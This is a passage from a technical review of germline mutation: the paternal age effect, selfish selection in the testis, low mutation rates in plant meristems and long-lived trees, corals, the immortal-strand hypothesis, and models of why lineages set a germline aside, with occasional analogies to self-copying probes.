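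The same samples also allowed a limited test of the germline's isolation. Men who smoked or drank more had more mutations in their blood, but Neville and colleagues found no significant effect of either habit on mutations in sperm. The sample was small, and earlier work had weakly linked smoking to germline mutation. Chemotherapy does increase germline mutations, so the protection is incomplete.

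### Copying errors, damage and the age of the parents

The textbook explanation for the father's larger contribution is that sperm come from cells that have divided more often. *Does Shoot Apical Meristem Function as the Germline* gives about 31 divisions between fertilised egg and egg cell in women. For men, *De novo mutations, genetic mosaicism and human disease* gives 34 divisions in the embryo, 23 a year from age 15, and four in the final production of sperm, for a total of 153 at age 20, 383 at 30 and 613 at 40.

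If copying errors and damage both contribute, the number of mutations M in a gamete is

M = d₁μ₁ + d₂μ₂ + … + δt

where d is the number of divisions in each stage of development, μ is the average number of errors per division in that stage, δ is the number of mutations that damage causes each year, and t is the parent's age. The copying part follows *Interpreting the Dependence of Mutation Rates on Age and Time*, which lets the error rate differ between stages.

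For example, two parents aged 30 might have a child with 62 new single-base changes from their germlines. About four in five such changes come from the father, so he would have contributed 50 and the mother 12. The rates are the yearly increases measured by Jónsson and colleagues, which include some small insertions and deletions, but too few to affect the result.

| Assumption | Father at 30 | Mother at 30 |
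|---|---|---|
| Copying errors only, same rate per division throughout | 25 | 2 |
| Copying errors, plus equal damage in both sexes | 30 | 13 |
| Damage only, at a different yearly rate in each sex | 45 | 11 |
| Observed, approximately | 50 | 12 |

The first row spreads the father's 1.51 extra mutations a year over 23 cell divisions, which gives 0.066 errors per division. Multiplying by 383 divisions gives 25 mutations, half the real number. The mother's 31 divisions give two, and the model predicts no increase with her age because her egg cells stopped dividing before she was born. The second row counts the mother's yearly increase of 0.37 as damage and assumes the same damage in the father. Her total then fits, but his is still 20 too low. The last row leaves out cell division and comes closest for both parents.

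Copying errors could account for the father's missing mutations if early divisions were more error-prone, and there is evidence that the first division of the embryo is. But his 34 embryonic divisions would need to average about 0.8 errors each, 12 times the later rate. At that rate, the mother's 31 divisions would give her 25 mutations, twice as many as she has, even without any from DNA damage. Copying errors can therefore explain both parents' mutations only if early error rates also differ between the sexes.

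de Manuel, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *A paternal bias in germline mutation is widespread in amniotes*, add two observations that are hard to explain by division. At puberty, the male and female germlines have divided a similar number of times, yet the male one already has about 3.5 times as many mutations, and the ratio hardly changes afterwards. In a dozen other mammals, the ratio is between two and four whether the animals breed after months or decades. They also compared sex chromosomes with the other chromosomes in 42 species of mammals, birds and snakes. An X chromosome spends two-thirds of its generations in females, so it changes more slowly than the others if males mutate more. The average ratio came to 2.7 in mammals, 1.8 in birds and 1.7 in snakes.

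One proposal is that most germline mutations arise when cells repair damage incorrectly. If a cell repairs its DNA quickly but sometimes inserts the wrong base, the number of mutations depends on how much damage it has had to repair, and therefore on how much time has passed. Nerve cells, which no longer divide, gain mutations about as fast as many dividing cells do. *A comparison of humans and baboons* tested the rival view, that mutations depend on the number of cell divisions. Division counts in the two species predicted a stronger effect of the father's age in baboons and a larger excess of male mutations in humans, but neither prediction held.

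It is still unsettled how far copying errors explain these mutations. *The impact of paternal age on new mutations and disease* treats the buildup of mutations in the testis, at about the yearly rate measured in families, as evidence for copying errors in the sperm-producing stem cells. But damage in those cells would produce the same match. A better argument for copying errors is that the figure of 23 divisions a year is an estimate, and Moore and colleagues suggest that slow division may partly explain why spermatogonia have so few mutations. In fruit flies, both sexes have 35 or 36 germline divisions and similar mutation rates, which fits the copying explanation but would also fit one based on time if males and females breed at similar ages. None of this explains the yearly increase in mutations from the mother, which happens in cells that are not copying their DNA.

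### Selection inside the testis

Some mutations help a sperm-producing stem cell multiply, and its descendants then supply more of the sperm. The arithmetic so far leaves out any effect of mutations on the cells that carry them. The best-known examples are mutations at two positions in the gene *FGFR2* that cause Apert syndrome, in which the skull bones fuse too early and fingers and toes are joined. The syndrome is much more common among the children of older fathers. For disorders of this kind, Neville and colleagues cite increases of up to 1,000-fold in the number of affected births.

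Researchers who examined dissected testes found cells with mutations at these positions clustered in patches, as expected if mutant stem cells multiply faster. If the positions simply mutated very often, mutant cells should be scattered throughout the testis. *Cellular correlates of selfish spermatogonial selection* describes three cases, in different testes, where separate sperm-producing tubules carried different mutations, sometimes within a single thin slice. Each patch had evidently started from its own mutation, so patches arise repeatedly in the same man.

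By 2025, researchers had linked 13 genes to this process, all through mutations that make a protein more active. Neville and colleagues searched almost all human genes in 38 of their semen samples, and 263 cancer genes in 81. They compared mutations that alter a protein with "synonymous" ones, which change a base but leave the protein the same. If altering proteins made no difference to the stem cells, the two kinds would appear in the proportions that mutation alone produces, and the ratio would be 1. The measured ratio was 1.07 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.04 to 1.10), which implies that about 6.5 per cent of the single-base changes that altered a protein gave their cell an advantage. The ratio was 1.25 for genes that are highly active during sperm production and close to 1 for genes that are inactive there, as expected if the advantage arises in the testis.

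Forty genes showed significant selection, 31 of which had not been identified before. In nearly all of those 31, the favoured mutations disable the gene, so mutations can confer an advantage in many more ways than the earlier cases suggested. An estimated 0.5 per cent of sperm from men aged 30 carried a known advantageous mutation, compared with 2.6 per cent from men aged 70.

Many of these mutations harm the child. Neville and colleagues estimate that 2 per cent of sperm at the age of 30 and 4.5 per cent at 70 have a mutation likely to cause disease. Without selection, they would expect 0.73 and 1.6 per cent. Mutations known to be advantageous in the testis explain only about half of the excess, and the researchers suspect that unidentified genes explain the rest. Some affected sperm never fertilise an egg and some affected embryos die, so the proportion of affected births is probably lower.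 Selection between people then works against these mutations. In a database of about 125,000 people, disabling mutations were rarer than expected in 27 of the 31 genes where selection in the testis favours them.

Neville, Neuser and colleagues (2026), in *Mutation timing, accumulation, and selection in the male germline shape inheritance risk*, found little sign that fathers of children with disorders caused by new mutations are unusual men with large mutant patches. They sequenced sperm from 127 such fathers, and the overall mutation rates and the effects of age matched those of other men. In eight fathers of children with Apert syndrome, they could not find the child's mutation in several hundred sperm genomes per man. Six of the 127 had a harmful mutation that arose during their own embryonic development, present in 0.7 to 14.8 per cent of their sperm. Such mutations made up about 8 per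 cent of the burden of harmful mutations in the fathers' sperm, known advantageous ones about 18 per cent, and other rare mutations 74 per cent.

### When the protected store is a population

The sperm-producing stem cells are the animal's protected store, and they compete with each other despite being isolated from the rest of the body. They multiply for years before any offspring exist, and during that time selection acts only on how well they multiply. A mutation that helps a stem cell multiply can therefore spread whether or not it is good for the animal.

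A probe could run into the same problem if it kept many copies of its master design and regularly replaced old copies with new ones. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, and an error in one makes it 5 per cent more likely than the others to serve as the source for a replacement. Unless chance eliminates the error early, copies with it will make up about 12 per cent of the store after 100 rounds of replacement and about 95 per cent after 200. An error without that advantage would on average remain at one copy in 1,000. The advantage could come from something trivial. If the copier always uses the file that loads first, for example, an error that makes a file load faster will be copied more often.

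The analogy depends on whether the contents of a copy can affect how often it is copied. In a stem cell they can, because the cell uses the same DNA that it passes on. If a separate machine copies inert files on a fixed schedule, errors still occur, but they can't cause a file to be copied more often. The stored files could still be damaged while nobody is copying them, as the DNA in a mother's eggs can be.

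The human germline therefore lowers the rate of inherited change considerably, but not to near zero. At 1.17 × 10⁻⁸ changes per base per generation, a single line of descent gains about 31,000 single-base changes in 1,000 generations across the 2.66 billion bases that Porubsky and colleagues could examine. At a rate 7.6 times higher, like that of blood, it would gain as many in about 130 generations. Germline protection slows change but does not limit how far a lineage can eventually move from its starting point. We cannot tell from the comparison with blood how much of the benefit comes from separating the germline early, because germ cells may also repair their DNA better. Studying lineages without an early germline, such as plants and corals, offers a way to separate the two effects.

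## Plants, corals and yeasts: lineages without an early germline

Thale cress (*Arabidopsis thaliana*), a small weed, gains about 7 × 10⁻⁹ single-base changes per base per generation, according to *Does Shoot Apical Meristem Function as the Germline*. The human figure is 1.17 × 10⁻⁸. Nobody has firmly established that thale cress sets a germline aside early, so early separation may not be the only way to keep inherited mutations rare. But a thale cress generation lasts weeks and a human one decades, so trees and corals make a fairer comparison. They can live for centuries and appear to make their gametes from cells that also build the body.

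### The growing tip of a plant

Most animals finish forming their organs as embryos, while a plant makes new ones all its life. Its stems and leaves come from the shoot apical meristem, a small dome of dividing cells at the tip of each shoot. *Genetic and Epigenetic Mechanisms of Longevity in Forest Trees* describes how stem cells in the centre of the dome divide slowly, while the cells around them divide quickly and form the new organs. The dome also leaves behind side buds, which have their own meristems and can grow into branches with more buds. Flowers develop from meristems of the same kind.

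A pollen grain at the top of an old oak descends from a long series of meristem cells, many of which also had descendants in the wood and leaves. In Haig's terms, the germ-stem seems to last from the seed almost until the flower. A mutation in one meristem cell could then spread through a branch and into its seeds. *Somatic mutations inferred from RNA-seq data highlight the contribution of replication timing* describes this as the general consensus, though a disputed one.

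### Early or late separation

The main challenge to that consensus came from Lanfear (2018), in *Do plants have a segregated germline?* He collected statements from 42 papers that plants separate their germline late or have none, and argued that surprisingly little evidence supported them. Biologists had often treated separation and commitment as the same event. A plant cell commits to the germline when it changes which genes it uses, which in flowering plants happens just before the flowers form. But its ancestors could have stopped supplying cells to the body long before, without looking any different, so the time of commitment is only the latest possible time of separation. Plant cells hardly move, so a lineage could stay apart for years because of its position.

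Plants can also grow flowers from almost any tissue, which some biologists took as proof that they have no early germline. Lanfear replies that a plant might normally have one and make a replacement only after losing it, for example to a grazing animal. The crustacean *Parhyale* similarly replaces its germ cells when experimenters destroy them.

To show that a plant has an early germline, researchers would need to find cells whose descendants all end up in reproductive tissue. French botanists in the mid-twentieth century thought they had found such cells in the *méristème d'attente*, or waiting meristem, which supposedly did not divide until flowering. Most botanists rejected the idea when they found that these cells were not completely inactive. Researchers studying chimeras, plants that contain genetically different cells, also found no embryonic cells that produced only reproductive tissue.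 This rules out a separate germline in the embryo for a few small, short-lived species. The germline could still separate at any time between then and flowering, and large trees could differ.

In 2016 Watson and colleagues treated the meristems of thale cress with a dye that becomes visible only after a cell has divided. According to Lanfear, most cells lit up soon afterwards and then faded as further divisions diluted the dye. A few first lit up just after the plant had started to flower. If those few had not divided until then, they could not have produced any leaves and would be a separate germline. Lanfear thinks this result still needs confirmation.

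He also proposed a test that would work on almost any large plant. Researchers would sequence leaves and pollen from several branches of one tree and use the somatic mutations to work out how the samples are related. If the germline separates late, the pollen from each branch should be most closely related to the leaf beside it. If it separates early, all the pollen samples should group together, apart from the leaves. The answer may vary between species, and even between flowers on the same plant. Ferns have only one stem cell at the tip of each shoot, so they cannot have an early germline.

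Lanfear is more confident of a weaker claim, that most flowering plants have a "functional germline", a slowly dividing lineage that supplies both the body and the gametes. Agata Burian reaches a similar conclusion in *Does Shoot Apical Meristem Function as the Germline*, arguing that the whole system of meristems serves the same function as an animal's germline. However, one mathematical model, based on mitochondria, predicts that plants should have a late and rapidly dividing germline.

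### Few divisions from seed to flower

The best support for a functional germline comes from microscopy. In 2016 Burian and colleagues repeatedly imaged living meristems in thale cress and tomato and traced which cells descended from which. A common genetic marker for stem cells labels 10 to 20 cells at the surface of the thale cress meristem, but only three or four of them functioned as stem cells, renewing themselves and supplying the cells around them. The same cells kept this role for seven to nine days, but no cell keeps it permanently. A cell stops being a stem cell when growth pushes it away from the centre, and a neighbour's daughter can then replace it.

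Side buds also begin only a few divisions away from these central cells. When a new leaf starts to form, a few cells at its base stop dividing. They can rest for weeks, or for years in some trees, before they become the meristem of a new branch. Most stem lengthening happens below the tip, so it adds no divisions to the cell line that leads to the next branch. According to Burian, a stem cell takes 3 to 12 days to divide in annual plants and 40 days or more in trees.

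| Line of descent | Estimated cell divisions |
|---|---|
| Annual plants such as thale cress and maize | 34–50 |
| A 50-year-old tree | about 100 |
| A tree with a million branch tips | 120 |
| A Sitka spruce 76 m tall | 135 |
| Human egg | about 31 |
| Human sperm, father aged 30 | 383 |

Burian leaves out the divisions inside the flower, whose number does not increase with the plant's age. Even so, a cell line in the spruce goes through far fewer divisions than one leading to the sperm of a 30-year-old man. The spruce's count stays low because branching multiplies the tips much faster than it adds divisions to any one line. If every tip forked in two, 20 rounds of forking would produce about a million tips, so 120 divisions per line would allow six per round.

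Burian also counts stem cell replacement as a protection, because a displaced stem cell takes its mutations with it. Replacement changes the distribution of mutations that don't affect the cell, but not their average number. With four stem cells, four times as many mutations arise as with one, but each has only a one in four chance of eventually taking over the meristem. The average therefore depends on how many mutations arise along a single line of cells.

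### Mutations in long-lived trees

Sequencing shows that large trees have fewer mutations than their size would suggest. Orr, Padovan and colleagues (2020), in *A phylogenomic approach reveals a low somatic mutation rate*, found that a eucalyptus 100 times larger than thale cress had only ten times its mutation rate per generation. Researchers who sequenced a 234-year-old oak also found a surprisingly low yearly rate. However, Hanlon, Otto and Aitken concluded in 2019 that somatic mutations substantially increase the mutation rate per generation in Sitka spruce.

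The low rates could mean that slow-growing trees copy their DNA less often, or that they suffer less lasting damage. *Somatic mutation rates scale with time not growth rate* (Satake, Imai and colleagues, 2024) compared two related rainforest species in Borneo to separate the effect of copying from that of time. The trunk of *Shorea laevis* thickens by 0.38 cm a year, and that of *Shorea leprosula* by 1.21 cm. The researchers sequenced leaves from seven branch tips, and a sample from the base of the trunk, in two trees of each species. The trees of both species averaged about 44 m tall. The researchers counted a mutation only if it appeared in two separate DNA extractions from the same sample, and a second sequencing method confirmed 31 of the 33 mutations they rechecked.

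The study found 728 and 234 mutations in the two slow-growing trees and 106 and 68 in the two fast-growing ones. Per metre of growth, the slow species gained 3.7 times as many mutations per base as the fast one. Per year, the two rates were almost equal, at 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ changes per base. If copying errors were the main cause, the rates per metre should have been similar, because trees of the same height with cells of similar size should need about the same number of cell divisions.

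Satake and colleagues express this as

μ = α + βτ

where μ is the number of mutations per base per cell division, α is the part due to copying errors, β is the number that damage causes per year, and τ is the time between divisions in years. They assume that τ is 3.2 times as long in the slow species, the same as the difference in growth. With copying errors alone, both species would gain mutations equally fast per metre. With damage alone, the slow species would gain them 3.2 times as fast, and if the two causes mattered equally in the fast species, the ratio would be 2.1. The measured ratio of 3.7 fits damage best, although it is slightly more than the model allows for any mixture.

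The trees' ages are rough estimates because these species do not form annual rings. The researchers divided trunk diameter by the species' average growth rate, which gave mean ages of about 256 and 66 years. For the slow species, the growth rate came from only two trees. The two sequenced trees of that species also differed considerably, with 7.1 × 10⁻⁹ changes per base per metre in one and 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ in the other. Leroy (2023), in *Re-evaluating the driving force behind mutations*, nevertheless took the results as evidence that age matters more than the number of cell divisions.

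Zhou, Schmied and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated growth increases the somatic epimutation rate in trees*, dispute that reading, using a stand of beeches that dates from 1822. Foresters began thinning parts of the stand around 1870, which gave the remaining trees there more room to grow. The researchers measured epimutations, which are accidental gains and losses of methyl groups on the DNA, some of which plants can pass on through their seeds. They felled two trees, one of which had added wood 1.8 times as fast as the other. The faster-growing tree's leaves gained epimutations 1.22 times as fast across the whole genome, and 1.66 times as fast in genes where the methyl marks depend most closely on DNA copying.

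They also compared opposite sides of the trunk in seven trees and reported a 2.64-fold greater difference between sides in the heavily thinned plot. That figure depends on subtracting a background nearly as large as the measurements. Before the subtraction, the difference between sides was only about 8 per cent greater in that plot.

Epimutations are some 10,000 times as common as DNA mutations and arise mainly when enzymes fail to restore methyl marks after DNA is copied. They could accumulate with growth even if most DNA mutations accumulate with time, so the beech and *Shorea* results may both be right. Zhou and colleagues expect DNA mutations to accumulate with growth too, because yearly rates differ 35- to 110-fold between plant species, which age alone cannot explain. But species could also differ in how well they repair their DNA.

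The human data left open how much early separation itself contributes, and the *Shorea* rates help answer that question. A father's 1.51 extra mutations a year, spread over 2.66 billion bases, come to about 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per base per year. The *Shorea* trees gained mutations about 1.4 times as fast, whereas human blood gains them 7.6 times as fast as sperm. The comparison is approximate because the methods differ, but Satake and colleagues note that earlier studies of trees outside the tropics found even lower rates. A line of cells that also builds the body can evidently mutate about as slowly as an early germline.

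Infrequent copying can explain part of this, and it is compatible with the finding that *Shorea* mutations accumulate with time. When cells seldom divide, copying errors are rare and DNA damage causes a larger share of mutations.

### Mutations that stay in one cell layer

The meristem of most flowering plants has layers, and cells in the two outer layers mostly divide sideways, so their descendants tend to stay in the same layer. Layer 1 forms the plant's skin, layer 2 forms the tissue beneath it and the gametes, and layer 3 forms the interior.

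Goel, Campoy and colleagues (2024), in *The vast majority of somatic mutations in plants are layer-specific*, used this arrangement to study mutations in a single apricot tree. The peel of an apricot comes from layer 1 and the flesh from layer 2, so they separated peel from flesh in fruits from seven branches and sequenced each. Of the 205 small mutations they found, 193 were in only one layer, 123 in layer 1 and 70 in layer 2. The other 12 appeared in both, but some of these may reflect imperfect separation of peel from flesh. Peel samples from distant branches were more alike in their mutations than peel and flesh from the same branch.

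Only mutations in layer 2 normally reach the seeds, so the apricot's meristem has a barrier that keeps skin mutations out of the next generation. The barrier is partial because layer 2 supplies both the flesh and the gametes. Mutations can also cross it, because a cell occasionally divides into the neighbouring layer. The barrier makes no difference when growers propagate a tree from cuttings, because cuttings contain all the layers. Twenty-one mutations in layer 1 were in all seven branches, compared with one in layer 2, and Goel and colleagues think the tree inherited them from the tree that supplied the cutting.

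Given this result, Lanfear's proposed test could mislead if researchers compared pollen with the skin of leaves. The pollen samples would group together simply because they come from layer 2, and this would look like an early germline. Lanfear had specified that the body samples should include tissue from the layer that makes the gametes. Ordinary leaf samples also miss mutations, since whole leaves next to the sampled fruits showed 49 of the 70 mutations from layer 2 and none of the 123 from layer 1.

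Satake and colleagues found no sign that selection favoured or removed somatic mutations within individual *Shorea* trees. But differences between trees of the same species included fewer protein-altering changes than expected, so selection had removed some harmful mutations between generations. *Shorea* may not be typical, since the title of a paper on sweet orange, *Somatic selection shapes mutation accumulation in Citrus sinensis*, states that selection does act within a plant.

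### The limits of protection in very old plants

An aspen can spread by sending up new trunks from its roots, forming a clone, a stand of trees that all come from one seed. *Growing old while staying young* describes a clone called Pando, which has about 47,000 trunks and weighs some 5.8 million kilograms. All of it grew from two tiny clusters of meristem cells in a single seed.

Mutations that reduce fertility can build up in such a clone because it can keep growing without seeds or pollen. *Aging in a Long-Lived Clonal Tree* reports that the aspen clones in its sample had lost 8 per cent of their fertility on average, and that the oldest had less than a quarter of its pollen fertility left. A pollen grain has only one set of chromosomes, so it has no second copy to compensate for a faulty gene. The decline occurred even though infrequent cell division had slowed it.

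Meristems also have protections unrelated to copying. They usually stay free of viruses even when the rest of the plant is infected, and *The leaves fall, yet the tree endures* attributes this to RNA interference, which destroys viral RNA there. Growers use the effect to raise virus-free plants from meristem tissue. This protection isolates the meristem from viruses without an early germline, but it does nothing about mutations in the meristem's own DNA.

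### Corals and other animals with lifelong stem cells

A coral colony grows as small animals called polyps bud from one another. *Adaptive Potential of Intracolonial Genetic Variability in Coral Populations* cites an estimate of 100 million somatic mutations in a typical branching colony 30 cm across. The figure includes mutations in the algae that live inside the coral, and it does not show how many of the mutations could reach an egg or sperm.

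Sequencing studies of parents, gametes and larvae suggest that corals can pass somatic mutations to their offspring. *Spatially restricted coral bleaching as an ecological manifestation of within-colony heterogeneity* reports such inheritance in coral larvae, although it is still unclear whether corals have distinct germ cells. *Mutations in coral soma and sperm imply lifelong stem cell renewal* infers from shared and unshared mutations that stem cells keep renewing throughout a colony's life and that selection acts between cell lineages.

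In *Acropora palmata*, a Caribbean reef-building coral, somatic mutations often remain in a small proportion of a colony's cells, but a larva that inherits one will normally have it in every cell. *Mosaic Accumulation of Somatic Genetic Variation and Estimates of Age* notes that trees pass rare somatic mutations to their offspring in the same way. It also found fewer mutations than expected in the coral's protein-coding DNA. Either selection had removed cells with harmful mutations, or the cells repair important genes more accurately, or both.

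In the freshwater polyp *Hydra* and its marine relative *Hydractinia*, stem cells called i-cells can form both body cells and germ cells in the adult. Planarian flatworms and some sponges also form germ cells throughout adult life from stem cells that can become several kinds of tissue. In sea urchins, an intermediate case, a group of unspecialised cells separates from the rest in the embryo and at first does not divide, but commits to the germline only later. Lanfear suggests that plants might also separate future germ cells before committing them.

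### Keeping the oldest strand

In all these lineages, a cell makes its new DNA from DNA that is itself a copy. The molecular biologist John Cairns suggested in 1975 that some stem cells might avoid part of this problem. When a cell copies its DNA, the two strands separate and each becomes the template for a new partner. Each daughter cell therefore gets one older and one new strand of every chromosome. For each chromosome, one daughter's older strand was also a template in the previous round of copying, while the other daughter's was made in that round.

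Cairns proposed the immortal-strand hypothesis, in which a stem cell always keeps the chromosomes with the oldest DNA strands and the daughter that becomes ordinary tissue gets the others. Copying errors arise in new strands, so they would pass to the daughters that become tissue. Cairns had cancer in mind, but the same mechanism in a germline would reduce inherited mutations.

Suppose each round of copying puts an average of 0.1 errors into each new set of strands. If the cell distributes its chromosomes at random, it has an even chance at each division of keeping the younger of the two templates, along with any errors in it. After 100 divisions, its templates would contain about five copying errors on average. A cell that always kept the oldest strands would have none in its templates, and every daughter would receive strands copied directly from the original.

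Vadlamudi and Aanen review mixed evidence on whether dividing cells sort older DNA strands from newer ones. In most experiments, researchers label the DNA of dividing cells and track where the labelled strands go. In the fungus *Aspergillus nidulans*, nuclei with older strands moved consistently to the growing tips. Stem cells in the intestine and tongue appeared to retain older strands, and in another experiment daughter cells with older templates stayed immature while those with newer ones began to specialise. But several studies of mouse stem cells found that the strands separated at random.

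Even where cells sort their DNA strands, they may do it for a different reason, such as giving the two daughter cells different chemical marks. Matching chromosomes sometimes exchange pieces during copying, which mixes old and new DNA. Some tissues probably sort their strands unequally, but researchers have not shown that this lowers the mutation rate.

Vadlamudi and Aanen apply the idea to baker's yeast (*Saccharomyces cerevisiae*), a single-celled fungus that reproduces by budding small daughter cells from a larger mother cell. A mother cell can produce about 26 daughters before dying. When glucose is plentiful, yeast cells ferment it into ethanol and multiply quickly. When the glucose runs out, they switch to using the ethanol, and the population only roughly doubles over the next few days.

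Vadlamudi and Aanen think that doubling is more likely to come from a small fraction of cells that keep dividing, whose daughters do not divide, than from every cell dividing about once. If those mothers were all young enough to produce 26 daughters, one cell in 26 could double the population. The daughters would go into a resting state and start new populations when food returned, while most of the cells from the fast-growth period would die without descendants. On this hypothesis, the mothers that keep dividing are the germline and the cells that die are the soma.

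They also suggest that these mothers keep the oldest DNA strands and pass newer copies to their daughters. Keeping the oldest strands would make little difference during fast growth, because both cells from each division go on to have about the same number of descendants. Once only the mother keeps dividing, an error in her templates can reach all her later daughters, whereas an error in a new strand reaches only one. The ageing mother would then have DNA with fewer copying errors than that of her healthier daughters.

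Experiments support some of this. Growth after the switch is slow and roughly linear, and researchers can separate resting cells, which survive starvation and later multiply, from others that soon lose the ability to reproduce. It remains conjecture that a fixed group of mothers produces the resting cells, or that those mothers keep the oldest strands. The daughters might stop dividing simply because they are too small to start a new division without food. The two main experiments on strand sorting in yeast also disagree. Williamson and Fennell reported unequal sorting, but Neff and Burke later found none with a similar design.

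Vadlamudi and Aanen present no new data but propose several tests. Researchers could trap single cells on a chip and film which ones keep dividing. They could mark the original strands with methyl groups, using a bacterial enzyme that works in yeast, then look for the marks in mothers and daughters. They could also sequence both kinds of cell to see whether new mutations appear mainly in the daughters, although yeast mutates so rarely that this might require a strain with a higher mutation rate.

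A retained template is the closest biological equivalent to a master design that a probe keeps and copies repeatedly. It would be less secure than a stored file, because the strand sits in a working cell, where chemicals can damage it. Repair enzymes often use the partner strand as a guide, so they could also transfer a copying error from the new strand to the old one. The template is also lost when the mother cell dies, after about 26 divisions. The next population then has to start from a daughter, whose oldest strands are already copies. Probes that each give their successors a copy of their own master would likewise form a chain of copies.

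## Models: why some lineages set a germline aside and others do not

Humans set their germline aside in the embryo, while plants appear to do so late or not at all. Yet the line of cells that leads to a human egg divides only slightly fewer times than the one that leads to a flower in some annual plants. Biologists have four main explanations for early sequestration. It may limit mutation, stop selfish cells from reaching the next generation, preserve the quality of mitochondria (which supply most of an animal cell's energy), or let some cells do work that damages DNA while others keep theirs intact.

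### Limiting mutation

The first explanation is that selection favours an early germline because it reduces the number of harmful mutations in gametes. Lanfear lists three ways an early germline could do this. It keeps out DNA from body cells, which probably mutate faster because of their metabolic activity. It allows germ cells to divide less often than neighbouring cells. It also makes it more worthwhile to shelter germ cells from heat and ultraviolet light.

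A line of cells that also builds the body could divide slowly and stay sheltered, but cells that occasionally joined it from other tissues would undo much of the benefit. Suppose the protected line gains one mutation in a lifetime and other body cells gain ten. If one gamete in ten comes from those other cells, the average rises from 1 to 1.9 mutations per gamete. A separate germline prevents this and lets the mutation rates of the germline and the body evolve independently. Lanfear cites suggestions that genetic differences within a plant help it resist grazers and disease. A plant with a separate germline could have a high mutation rate in its leaves without passing the harmful mutations to its seeds.

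This explanation assumes that the benefit of avoiding mutations outweighs the loss of cells the body could otherwise use. Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Somatic Cells under the Dirty Work Hypothesis*, cite mathematical models in which sequestration can evolve despite its disadvantages if the risk of destructive mutations is high enough. The benefit should be greatest in large, long-lived bodies, because their cells have more time and more divisions in which to mutate.

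### Shutting out selfish cells

A mutation can help a cell multiply while harming the body around it, as in cancer. A tumour normally dies with its host, but a selfish line of cells that also produced gametes could spread its mutation to the next generation. The biologist Leo Buss argued in *The Evolution of Individuality* (1987) that early sequestration evolved because it prevents this. A cell whose descendants cannot become gametes can pass on its genes only by helping its relatives in the germline. Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, read Buss this way, whereas Goldsby and colleagues describe his argument as one about limiting mutation. The two arguments overlap, but the one about conflict between cells concerns only mutations that benefit a cell line at the organism's expense.

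Richard Michod turned the conflict argument into mathematical models. In the version by Michod, Nedelcu and Roze (2003), in *Cooperation and conflict in the evolution of individuality*, a group of cells grows from a single cell, and mutations turn some cooperating cells into defectors, which may multiply faster. The fitness of a group without a germline is

W = k(1 + βf)

where k is the number of cells, f is the fraction that cooperate and β is the benefit of cooperation. A second gene can make the group set some cells aside as a germline, which then divides fewer times or mutates less. This leaves fewer cells to do the body's work, and the model has two ways of counting the loss:

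W = (k − K)(1 + βf) or W = (k − k′)(1 + βf)

In these versions, f is the fraction of cooperators among the body cells. K is the number of germ cells the group ends up with, and k′ is the number of body cells the set-aside cells would otherwise have produced.

The choice of formula matters a great deal when the germline separates early. Suppose a body grows to 1,024 cells in ten divisions and sets one cell aside after the first. That cell divides only five more times, producing 32 germ cells, but it would otherwise have produced half the body. The loss is therefore 32 cells, or 3 per cent of the body, under the first formula and 512 cells under the second. If the body waits until after the fifth division, the loss is 32 cells under either formula. Michod and colleagues accordingly found that early sequestration may or may not be advantageous, depending on which kind of loss the body incurs.

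*Multi-level selection of the individual organism* (Michod, 2022) treats the germline as one of the features that turn a group of cells into an organism. The germline limits selection among cells, which makes offspring groups resemble their parents more closely and so lets selection act on whole groups.

The main difficulty is that most animals already have a simpler defence, because they start life as a single cell. If a selfish mutation gets into an egg, every cell of the offspring has it and there are no cooperators to exploit, so the offspring should do badly against normal ones. *Animal Cell Differentiation Patterns Suppress Somatic Evolution* contrasts Buss's emphasis on the germline with David Queller's on this single-celled stage. Early sequestration could still reduce the number of offspring that inherit selfish mutations, but animals would need it less.

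Cases of selfish cells reaching the gametes are rare. The clearest animal example comes from *Botryllus*, a sea squirt whose colonies can fuse. Howe and colleagues describe strains that, after fusion, stop building the body and survive only in the partner's gonads and blood-borne stem cells. But these cells come from different fertilised eggs, so the conflict does not begin with a mutation inside one body. Some planarian flatworms should be at greater risk from selfish cells, because they reproduce only by splitting and have neither a single-celled stage nor an early germline. Yet laboratories have kept such strains for decades, and the worms seem to function as well as sexual ones.

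In *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity*, Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin (2024) compared 129 lineages of animals, plants, fungi and algae. Lineages that set aside a germline early had more cell types for their total number of cells, as expected if less conflict among cells allows more specialisation. However, the association came entirely from animals, and only five groups in the data had an early germline, four of them animals.

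An early germline also tended to occur in lineages that always pass through a single-celled stage, with a correlation of 0.74 (95 per cent credible interval 0.37 to 0.98). One might expect the opposite if the two were alternative defences against selfish cells. An organism that reproduces by budding or splitting needs stem cells throughout its body that can rebuild every tissue, including the germline. The paper suggests that the association may arise because this way of growing prevents early sequestration, whatever its benefits.

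### Copying errors and damage in mitochondria

Mitochondria have their own DNA, and offspring usually inherit them only from the mother. A cell has many mitochondria, some of which may carry harmful mutations. Before each division their number doubles, and each daughter cell receives a random half. Radzvilavicius, Hadjivasiliou and colleagues (2016), in *Selection for Mitochondrial Quality Drives Evolution of the Germline*, modelled how this random split affects the best time to set egg cells aside.

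The model has two mutation rates. Copying errors occur at rate μ_S each time the mitochondria double, so a germline that divides less often accumulates fewer copying errors. Background damage occurs at rate μ_B per unit of time, whether or not a cell divides, so early sequestration does not reduce it.

Extra divisions add copying errors, but they also make cells differ more. If a fertilised egg has M mitochondria and a fraction p of them are mutant, the variance of that fraction among cells after n divisions, leaving out new mutations, is

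V = p(1 − p)[1 − (1 − 1/(2M − 1))ⁿ]

For example, suppose there are 50 mitochondria and 20 per cent are mutant at the start. The table compares a germ cell set aside after three divisions with one formed after ten. The averages count copying errors but leave out background damage.

| | 3 divisions | 10 divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Spread between cells (standard deviation) | 7 percentage points | 12 percentage points |
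| Average mutant share, μ_S = 0.01 | 22% | 28% |
| Average mutant share, μ_S = 0.05 | 31% | 52% |

At the lower error rate, waiting makes the average gamete slightly worse, but more gametes end up with very few mutants. Others end up with a great many, and selection can remove these efficiently because fitness in the model falls faster as mutants accumulate. A cell's fitness is 1 − (m/M)², where m is the number of mutant mitochondria and M is the total number, so a cell with 20 per cent mutants has a fitness of 0.96 and one with 60 per cent has 0.64. When heavily loaded offspring fail to reproduce, many mutations disappear with them. Over several generations, this can more than compensate for the extra copying errors. At the higher error rate, ten divisions add so many mutations that hardly any good gametes remain, and it is better to stop early.

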